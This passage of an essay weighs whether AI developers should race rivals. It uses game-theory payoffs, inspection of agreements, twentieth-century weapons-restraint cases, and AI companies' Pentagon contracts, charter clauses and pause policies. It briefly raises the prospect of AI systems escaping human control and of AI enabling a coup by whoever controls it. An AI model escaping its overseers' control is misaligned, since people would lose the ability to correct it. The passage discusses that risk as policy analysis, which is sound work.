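The game gave the side that held back a payoff of 1 when its rival won, which is a mild defeat. Suppose that being dominated by the rival is worth −5 instead. If the risk is 10 per cent whenever anyone races, we would have to be about 94 per cent sure that the rival would hold back before doing so ourselves, up from 69 per cent. If two racers create more danger than one, the risk with two would have to exceed 62.5 per cent, up from 17.5 per cent, for holding back to be better whatever the rival did. So two people can agree about every danger of racing and still disagree about whether to race, because they disagree about how bad it would be to be dominated by China.

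Anthropic considers the Chinese Communist Party the regime most able to use advanced AI to entrench authoritarian rule. Amodei goes further and expects a Chinese lead to threaten democracies with military domination. Bauschard thinks this argument leaves out most of the steps. Even with a top-ranked AI model, a country that wants drones still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units that will use them. A specific gap would be far more alarming than first place on a leaderboard, for example if China could disable American infrastructure and American systems couldn't counter the attack.

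He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. When Amodei discusses safety, he fears that AI will escape human control, but when he discusses China, he imagines AI obeying the Chinese state. This criticism is a little unfair, because Amodei mentions both possibilities for China. But the two possibilities support different policies. The United States has a strong reason to share what it knows about safety if Chinese systems would probably escape control, and a stronger reason to stay ahead if they would probably obey.

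It also matters how bad an American victory would be. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would also let whoever controlled it dominate Americans. The controller might be one company, the head of a project or part of the security services, and a coup would become much easier. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner, who like Amodei hoped to use a lead to work on safety, assumed that Washington would want to use it that way and that China would not attack first.

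An American victory would still be less bad than a Chinese one, because American courts, elections and newspapers give people some chance of resisting whoever controls the AI, while people in China have far less. But the difference is smaller than it would be if an American victory simply preserved democracy.

People also disagree about values, and better forecasts wouldn't settle that disagreement. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that considers falling under a rival's power as bad as human extinction. Such a state would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction from its own AI to avoid a 20 per cent chance that China built it instead. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test.

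### Verification and cheating

Supporters of racing can accept most of these objections and still argue that mutual restraint isn't feasible, because neither side can rely on a promise it can't verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a forbidden AI project might use the same chips as a legal one, and satellites can't detect a better algorithm. A side that cheated might need only a few months of secret work, so the other side would discover the violation too late and lose the lead because it had held back.

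Some of the people who make this argument would rather not race. eWeek reports that Amodei and Hassabis are both willing to slow down somewhat if Chinese companies agree to do the same. But Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that without very strong evidence of danger, the United States and China both have good reason to keep going, because AI has so much economic and military value.

The game gives a rough idea of how good inspection would have to be. Imagine a rival that dismisses the catastrophe altogether, so that for this rival the original payoffs apply. Inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability d, after which both sides race and each gets 2. Cheating is then worth

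2d + 4(1 − d) = 4 − 2d

to the rival, which is less than the 3 it gets by keeping the agreement if d is above 50 per cent. Inspection that misses many violations could therefore still be enough. But if the rival believes that winning alone would let it dominate the world, and values that at 10, inspectors must catch more than seven cheats in eight. The belief in a decisive advantage that makes people want to race also makes an agreement harder to keep.

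Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about inspection. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and to have few ties to the rest of the economy, and they say arms agreements have worked best under those conditions. The first expectation is doubtful because, in 2026, the companies that build the strongest models also sell AI to ordinary customers and use the same kinds of chips for both.

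Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish inspection, which shows whether a rival is cheating on an agreement, from enforcement, which ensures that cheating leaves the rival worse off, for example through severe economic sanctions. They admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. Inspectors might also learn secrets that help their own side compete. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement based on monitoring large data centres may only be temporary.

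Holding back can be a serious mistake if the rival cheats, as defenders of racing rightly say, but this supports racing after an agreement has failed much more than racing before anyone has tried to make one. Lifland takes roughly this position. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

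The pause at the start of this plan is its riskiest part, because China could use the time to catch up. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how long the pause lasts and how quickly the United States could restart. If Parrack is right about computing power, the United States would lose little of its lead in a few months. A laboratory that is already six months behind has no lead to give up, and it can't negotiate for its government.

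Inspection also can't change what a rival believes about the danger. In the game, a competitor that puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent will want to race even against one that holds back, while one that puts it at 10 per cent will not. Sharing evidence of danger could therefore partly replace an agreement, and so could sharing ways to make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so without trusting the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

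## What history shows about giving up an advantage

A model with invented payoffs can show when holding back would make sense, but not how rivals behave when somebody does. Four cases from the twentieth century give some evidence of that. In each, some people said a weapon or tactic was too valuable to give up while a dangerous enemy might have it, and others thought it was wrong to build or use.

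### The bomb Germany was not building

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was working in England when the Second World War began. He disliked the idea of building an atomic bomb, but German scientists had discovered nuclear fission and might build one first. He convinced himself that "the only way to stop the Germans from using it against us" was to have a bomb too and threaten to retaliate (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*). He never meant the Allies to drop it, even on Germany.

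By early 1944 Rotblat was at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalls a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. At the time, thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day to hold down the German army. When Rotblat learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

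Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat thought that most of the others had no moral scruples about the work. Among those who did, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some feared for their careers. Others now argued that the bomb would end the war with Japan quickly and save American lives. That may have been a good argument, but saving soldiers in a war the Allies were winning is a much weaker reason to build a terrible weapon than the original one, which was to keep Hitler from having the only bomb.

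The original fear also persisted after the evidence no longer supported it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943, two years before the first atomic test, that Germany would not get a bomb. They did not try hard to tell their American colleagues, who didn't accept what they did hear. Rotblat had his own doubts well before he left, but in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* he said he kept working because the Germans might find a shortcut. It is almost impossible to prove that a secretive enemy has not found a shortcut, so this fear could have justified continuing for as long as the war lasted.

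When the Manhattan Project began, it was reasonable to believe that Germany would take the lead if the Americans held back. That was no longer true by the time most of the work was done, but almost nobody at Los Alamos checked. The case doesn't show whether rivals exploit restraint, because Germany had stopped pursuing a bomb and the Americans had not.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. Unlike Coxon, he couldn't use it to persuade anyone, because the laboratory's intelligence chief insisted that he keep his reason secret and say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Forty years later, he was not sure he would behave differently in a similar war.

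### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and officials wanted to answer with a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". The physicist Edward Teller was its leading advocate. The Super would use an atomic explosion to set off a much larger fusion explosion, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers what they thought.

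When the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met at the end of October, none of the eight members present supported a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but objected that there was no limit to how powerful such a bomb could be, and that anyone who used it would be choosing to kill a vast number of civilians.

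The members disagreed about what to promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, favoured unilateral restraint and wanted the United States to commit itself never to build the weapon. They thought an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred something closer to conditional restraint, in which the president would call the programme wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge against it. They thought other countries could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

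Fermi and Rabi used the more absolute moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". The majority argued that its dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage, which is a judgement about outcomes. Yet *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that Fermi reluctantly concluded that America would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did, whereas Oppenheimer and Conant opposed it even then. The paper also shows how often these men changed their minds. Oppenheimer and Fermi both supported work on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and supported it again by 1947.

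Supporters of developing the hydrogen bomb thought the Soviet Union would eventually build one. If it did, they believed, a United States that had given up the weapon would become a second-class power at best and have to surrender at worst. They also saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. President Truman agreed that the country should proceed and announced the decision on 31 January 1950.

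The United States exploded its first true hydrogen bomb, a ten-megaton device called Mike, on 1 November 1952. A Soviet test in August 1953 got part of its energy from fusion, but it yielded only a few hundred kilotons and used a design that couldn't be scaled up in the same way. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb on 23 November 1955.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York later asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored it. He assumes that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have prompted an American crash programme, with better computers and more fusion research to draw on than in 1950. His dates are as follows.

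| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **Worst plausible alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |
| **Most probable alternative** | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |

In the most probable case, York expects that the Soviets would have been delayed without the Mike test, which showed their scientists that a better design existed and whose fallout may have given them clues to it. Even in the worst case, he thinks a few months' difference would have mattered little, because going from a first test to a large stockpile takes years and the United States had more factories. The United States had also tested a 500-kiloton atomic bomb in November 1952, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

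Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, believed that any American renunciation would have looked like a clever feint or worse, according to an encyclopedia entry on EncycloSearch. His view makes both the committee's hope of setting an example and York's most optimistic outcome less plausible. In that outcome, to which York gave much less than an even chance, a delay might have let Eisenhower and Khrushchev agree to ban the weapon. Sakharov's view does not affect the two alternatives in the table, because York assumes in both that Moscow would have ignored American restraint.

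York's conclusion still rests on guesses about what might have happened. He also knew that the Soviets had needed almost six years, which nobody, including Truman, could be sure of in January 1950. His strongest point, which the committee also made at the time, is that the United States could already destroy Soviet cities without the Super. That made restraint less risky, but it is an uncomfortable basis for a moral stand, because the committee wanted to give up one means of killing civilians while relying on another. In the same report, it recommended more intense work on battlefield atomic weapons.

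### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced all biological weapons for the United States, including those that only incapacitated. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he explained that they had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including the risk of global epidemics. He hoped that other nations would follow the example.

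The same facts gave him strategic reasons to give up the weapons. A weapon that depends on the weather, takes days to work and might infect your own troops is not much use to a general. Those who wanted to keep the weapons argued that the threat of retaliation in kind would deter a germ attack, but nuclear weapons already offered a more reliable threat. Germ weapons are also cheap. If the United States kept proving that they worked, it would help poorer countries acquire a weapon of mass destruction, so it had a selfish interest in making such weapons disreputable.

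The renunciation was not quite total, because *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the formal order, still allowed research into offensive uses where defence required it. A suspicious rival could have seen that as a loophole, but the military destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the factories.

Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The two superpowers removed the ban on research and the provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

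At the end of 1971, just before signing, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. The West had no firm proof until the director of one institute defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to shut the programme down, without success, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied it.

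The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best historical evidence for people who think that restraint invites exploitation. The Soviet Union joined a ban on these weapons, then cheated on an enormous scale while the United States complied. But American restraint may not have caused the cheating, since the Soviet programme dated from 1928 and might have grown anyway.

Soviet leaders may not have believed that the United States had given up its biological weapons. American intelligence had been feeding Moscow false information about US weapons research through a double agent, and kept doing so after Nixon's announcement, so Soviet officials heard that the United States had kept a secret programme. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas thought these stories might have led to the huge expansion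 of Soviet anthrax production. In 2014, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the stories had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true if the lies influenced which weapons the Soviets made but not whether they made any. If the lies did matter, the Soviets did some of their cheating to keep up with an American programme that had already ended.

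The Soviet Union also gained nothing obvious from its programme. Leitenberg found that its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, which left Europe and China as the likely targets. The treaty's failure therefore mostly endangered people other than Americans. An American germ arsenal would have protected them only if Moscow feared it more than nuclear retaliation, which seems unlikely. The people the programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

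Because of the convention, Soviet leaders had to lie about the programme for decades, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that it had existed. This is some evidence of a norm, although a weak one, because Russia never opened its three main military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

### Submarines and the Dönitz judgment

Submarines are most effective against merchant ships when they attack without warning, but this leaves sailors and passengers to drown. German submarines attacked this way in the First World War. Afterwards Britain, which depended on imports, tried to have submarines banned. When that failed, it settled for limits on how navies could use them. Under rules agreed in London in 1930 and restated in 1936, if a merchant ship stopped when ordered to, a submarine could not sink it before moving everyone on board to a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as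 safe only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was near.

Germany accepted these rules and then broke them during the Second World War. The United States broke them too, starting on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

After the war, the Allies tried Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its whole navy. The prosecution relied heavily on an order he issued in September 1942, according to *How a US War Crime Against a German Rescue Mission Helped Exonerate* (2025). A German submarine had sunk the British liner Laconia, found Italian prisoners on board, and broadcast an appeal for help rescuing them. An American aircraft bombed the submarine while it was carrying survivors. Dönitz then ordered his crews not to rescue anyone, and prosecutors argued that he really wanted them to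 murder survivors.

Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes Kranzbühler as saying he wanted to show that the American navy had interpreted the London rules in exactly the same way as the German navy, and that the German conduct was therefore legal. He did not argue that the Americans were criminals too.

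The judges did not accept this. They found no proof that Dönitz had ordered the killing of survivors, but held that he had broken the 1936 rules by forbidding rescue and by sinking neutral ships without warning. However, they based his ten-year sentence on his other crimes, including waging aggressive war, and excluded these breaches, citing a British order to sink ships on sight near Norway and Nimitz's answers about the Pacific.

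The result is close to Heath's view that a rival's cheating is at best an excuse. American conduct reduced Dönitz's punishment but did not make his own conduct lawful. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* is more critical of the result, and describes the case as showing both a "normative incoherency" and the pressure that necessity puts on established rules. It would certainly have been hard to punish a German admiral for a method that an American admiral had used openly and successfully.

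Neither navy held back for long, so neither exploited the other's restraint. The London rules were probably too demanding. A submarine that surfaces to search a merchant ship loses its main protection, and the ship can carry guns or radio for help. A small submarine also has no room for a liner's passengers. The United States could give up biological weapons and lose almost nothing, but a navy that followed the London rules lost most of the military value of its submarines.

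### Necessity and the Hostages case

The Nuremberg judges were lenient about submarine warfare because the Allies had fought in the same way. An older German doctrine, *Kriegsraison*, would have offered Dönitz a different defence, that Germany needed to fight that way. German writers on the laws of war summed up the doctrine in a proverb meaning that the necessities of war come before its customs. On this view, the ordinary rules bind an army only until following them would prevent it from escaping extreme danger or achieving the aim of the war.

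Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg used similar reasoning on 4 August 1914, when he told the German parliament that troops were entering neutral Belgium because "necessity knows no law". He also admitted that the invasion was wrong and said Germany would make it good once it had reached its military goals. A strict believer in Kriegsraison would not have needed to admit a wrong, because under that doctrine the rule no longer applies in cases of necessity.

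Kriegsraison is much looser than Walzer's supreme emergency, which requires a horrifying danger and still treats the act as a crime. Kriegsraison can apply whenever an army would otherwise lose, so it is almost purely an argument from advantage. Its weakness is that armies are most tempted to break the rules when they are losing, so a rule with this exception restrains only those who have little reason to break it.

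In the Hostages case, decided in February 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals whose troops had killed thousands of civilians in the Balkans in reprisal for partisan attacks. The troops' orders called for up to a hundred deaths for each German soldier killed. The generals pleaded military necessity. The judges rejected that defense, holding that armies must obey international law "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war".

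Necessity could still be a defence under rules of war that contain an exception for it, such as the rule against destroying enemy property. One defendant, Lothar Rendulic, had burned much of northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. They never came, but the judges acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary, given what he knew at the time. They convicted him of other crimes. A commander may therefore plead necessity only where the rule itself allows it. The tribunal also thought that killing hostages could be lawful as a last resort, which governments ruled out only in the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

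The judges who told defeated generals that they should have been willing to lose came from a country that had won, and they gave up nothing by saying so. No tribunal asked the American navy whether it would have accepted defeat in the Pacific to keep the submarine rules. A sceptic can fairly complain about who gets punished, but that complaint does not support Kriegsraison, which would have excused both sides.

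### Does restraint invite exploitation?

Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, has argued that American restraint usually fails. Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, disputes the idea that rivals build weapons mainly because the United States does, and will stop if it stops. His main example is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Its supporters expected the Soviet Union to build fewer missiles once it no longer had to overcome American defences. Instead, according to a Soviet general whom Payne cites, the treaty freed money for the next generation of missiles. Speaking at the same event as Payne, his colleague David Trachtenberg quoted the remark "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build" from Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary.

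Payne works for an institute that favours a strong nuclear arsenal, and he chose examples that suit his case. But the Soviet germ programme and Sakharov's opinion about the hydrogen bomb both support his argument. Anyone who gives up a weapon expecting a hostile government to be moved by the gesture will probably be disappointed.

Brown's remark is also a problem for those who favor matching a rival. If the Soviets built weapons regardless of what the Americans did, then American building did not stop them either. Supporters of matching have to show that the rival's weapon would give it an advantage the United States could not counter in some other way. York argues that this was not true of the hydrogen bomb, and it seems not to have been true of biological weapons. Restraint can therefore do a country little harm even when its rival does not reciprocate.

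It is harder to judge whether restraint builds norms. The submarine rules hardly affected how either navy fought, though they gave judges a standard to apply afterwards. The ban on biological weapons lasted, but one of the most powerful countries that signed it violated it from the day it came into force.

Four cases are too few to establish how often restraint succeeds. Even in a random sample of four where restraint worked in exactly two, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. These four are not a random sample, because they are famous for involving terrible weapons and great powers. Historians have much less to write about when a government quietly decides against a weapon and never regrets it, and if a government held back and was conquered, its archives may not have survived.

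The cases also provide evidence about different things. The biological weapons case is the only one in which a government gave up a weapon on its own while its rival carried on. Truman rejected restraint, so York had to imagine what restraint would have led to. Rotblat was one man who left a project after its rival had already quit, and the submarine rules were a mutual promise that both sides broke.

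In both American cases, the people who proposed restraint could also point to a large nuclear arsenal that would still protect the country. The laboratory in the medical-records case has no such substitute, because the example assumes that nothing else will close the gap. A director who wanted to learn from Nixon would first have to ask whether that assumption is true.

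## What AI companies have given up or defended

Nixon gave up weapons that his generals could easily do without. AI companies have occasionally given up something they wanted to keep, but more often they have loosened a limit and blamed the competition.

### The Pentagon refusal

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Early in 2026, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, said it would sign contracts only with companies that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contracts had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. On 26 February, Amodei refused to drop either exclusion in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

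In terms of the argument from advantage, the means were the two excluded uses and the advantage was a stronger military. Those uses would have harmed Americans under surveillance and anyone near an unreliable weapon.

Amodei gave a different reason for each refusal. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but considered today's AI too unreliable for them and offered to help improve it, so better technology could change his judgement. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, because the government may already buy records about people without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Like the red lines in his January essay, this limit makes more sense as a protection for democracy than as a side constraint. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work in the same passage, whereas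 a constraint based on each person's right to privacy would protect people abroad too.

The government's best reply is that Anthropic is unelected, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a kind of surveillance. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer told an appeals court the main issue was trust, because Anthropic might add new red lines later. A military can't easily base its plans on a supplier that may withdraw during a crisis. That is a good reason for the Department to buy from another company, which Amodei accepted it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic.

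President Trump nevertheless told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the finance chief's estimate that the government's actions could cost several billion dollars of 2026 revenue. Anthropic was asking a court for help, so it had a reason to stress the damage. In the same month, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Both statements could be true if many customers misread the label and left anyway. The defence work certainly shrank, since Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

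The courts have disagreed about the punishment. In August a California judge found that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel label under a different law. The majority thought the Department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

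OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department the day after Amodei's statement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits and a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company accepted "all lawful purposes", but it supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems and keeps its staff involved. Days later it added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially bought data, which covers the example Amodei gave. The contract's limit on weapons is looser, because it applies only where law or Department policy already requires human control. OpenAI answers that the contract fixes today's laws and policies as the standard, and that a model in the cloud can't power a fully autonomous weapon.

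Google followed in April with a contract for "any lawful government purpose", a day after more than 580 employees urged its chief executive to refuse such terms. According to The Next Web, the contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The phrase "should not" reads more like a preference than a prohibition. Google said it was proud to join a broad group of companies supporting national security. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had also agreed to supply models for classified work.

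Anthropic's public quarrel with the Pentagon may have helped OpenAI to get explicit wording on surveillance, though nobody outside the negotiations can tell. George's colleague would say that Anthropic achieved nothing, since the Pentagon found other suppliers within days, but that may be too pessimistic. On the other hand, every AI company has now seen how a refusal can hurt the company that makes it.

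The military seems to have lost little from the two exclusions themselves. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had never slowed the armed forces' use of its models. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks all sides were content with the original contract until that week. If so, even someone who judged only by outcomes could have refused to drop the exclusions.

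Amodei also mentions that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It did so to protect the American lead, so the lost money was a cost of competing rather than of restraint.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI promised in its charter, published in April 2018, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety. It said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

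The clause implies that one premise of the argument from advantage can be false. If the leading rival is careful and well-intentioned, its victory would not be much worse than OpenAI's own, so nothing justifies a dangerous race against it. The clause also doesn't require rivals to make the same promise, so OpenAI can't use their not having made it as an excuse.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and a competitor is a poor judge of both. It still competes with Anthropic and Google, so either it believes that no rival has met the condition or it no longer treats the clause as binding. Its choice to keep competing can be read charitably, because several companies are close together and assisting one would not stop the others.

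OpenAI has also changed since 2018, when it was a non-profit research laboratory. It now has investors who would lose a great deal if it stopped competing. They knew or could have known about the charter, so their losses don't release OpenAI from its promise. If OpenAI ignored the clause when its condition was met, it would harm everyone exposed to the race it had promised to end.

### Google's weapons pledge

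Google also made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used its AI to analyse drone footage. It said it would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue.

In a blog post explaining the change, Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They also argued that AI had become a general technology used by billions of people, and promised human oversight and respect for international law.

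The executives' best argument is that democracies need defending, and a company that benefits from that defence shouldn't leave all the work to others. Someone who accepts Anscombe's view of murder can agree, since she objected to killing innocent people, not to making weapons. But the executives didn't identify anything the pledge had prevented democracies from doing, and a general claim about competition doesn't show that dropping the pledge would change who wins.

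Removing a list doesn't hurt anyone by itself, but someone could later use Google's products to harm people, so how bad the change was depends on what Google sells. Its record since then is mixed. The Next Web reports that on the day Google confirmed its classified contract, news emerged that it had quietly dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms. Google evidently still turns some work down, but employees and the public can no longer tell in advance which work it will refuse.

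### Paying for copyrighted work

OpenAI warned that American companies would lose to China without access to copyrighted work. But authors may lose income to models trained on their books. If OpenAI is wrong that such training is fair use, it must still explain why it couldn't pay them.

Even if AI developers need access to books, it doesn't follow that they need free access. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies it had downloaded. Anthropic remained one of the leading AI companies afterwards.

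Anthropic's settlement doesn't prove that every developer could pay for every work it uses. It covered pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. A developer that needs billions of web pages can't negotiate with each owner, and a small company could not afford what Anthropic paid. These are good objections to requiring individual permission, but they don't apply to a compulsory licence, under which anyone may use a work for a fee set by law. American musicians already record one another's songs under such a system. American developers would have to pay the fee, but they would keep their access and authors would be paid.

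### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy stated that its safety-level system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The company removed that commitment in February 2026, blaming "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost. It hoped to keep its place among the leading developers, and the public bears the risk.

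Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. Society faces the total risk from all developers. If a careful company paused while careless ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

Some invented numbers show what this argument requires. Suppose five companies each create an independent 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is

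1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096

or 9.6 per cent. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 7.8 per cent. To cancel that benefit, each of the other four would have to become about a quarter more dangerous, with its risk rising from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Anthropic therefore has to believe that its presence makes its rivals considerably safer.

Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which is some evidence that the policy influenced them. But Anthropic's own commitment was unconditional at the time, so its strictness may have been part of what influenced them. Anthropic has since given up that commitment, though it concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

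Anthropic had other reasons besides competition for giup its old promise. Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the strictest level of security "currently not possible". The company could have kept the promise in name by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it chose to admit the problem openly.

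This is a good answer to the charge of dishonesty but a less convincing reason to drop the commitment, because a promise to stop until a system is safe matters most when nobody knows how to make it safe. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. If Anthropic had meant its pause to depend on what rivals did, it could have written that in 2023.

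The new policy does include conditional commitments, which concern "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The commitments cover three situations:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary.
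- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with at least one careless rival. Anthropic's own argument predicts such a race, which is also when the argument from advantage is most tempting. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best, but this does not commit it to pausing.

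Anthropic used that freedom on 30 November, when it delayed its next model by six weeks to improve its protections against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could be extended in January. This was unilateral restraint, since it didn't depend on what rivals did. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, which doesn't necessarily stop a company from training a model or using it internally. The delay may also have cost Anthropic little. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence against the assumption that investors always punish caution.

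The table shows how each position would judge a company that used the disputed means.

| | Judging by outcomes | Side constraints | Emergency exception | Rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allowing the Pentagon's two uses** | Wrong unless they add a lot to defence | Wrong if they violate rights | Wrong without an imminent catastrophe | Wrong, as the people harmed are not the rival |
| **Ignoring OpenAI's charter clause** | Wrong if stepping aside would make AGI safer | Wrong if the clause is a binding promise | Permitted only to avert a catastrophe | Wrong, as the clause didn't depend on rivals' promises |
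| **Dropping Google's weapons pledge** | Depends on what Google then sells | Permitted if no promise binds it and its products don't target innocent people | Wrong if the pledge was binding, as competition is not an emergency | Permitted only if keeping the pledge means defeat |
| **Training on books without paying** | Wrong if paying would cost little of the lead | Depends on what rights authors have | Wrong if authors have a right to refuse | Permitted only if paying would ruin the company |
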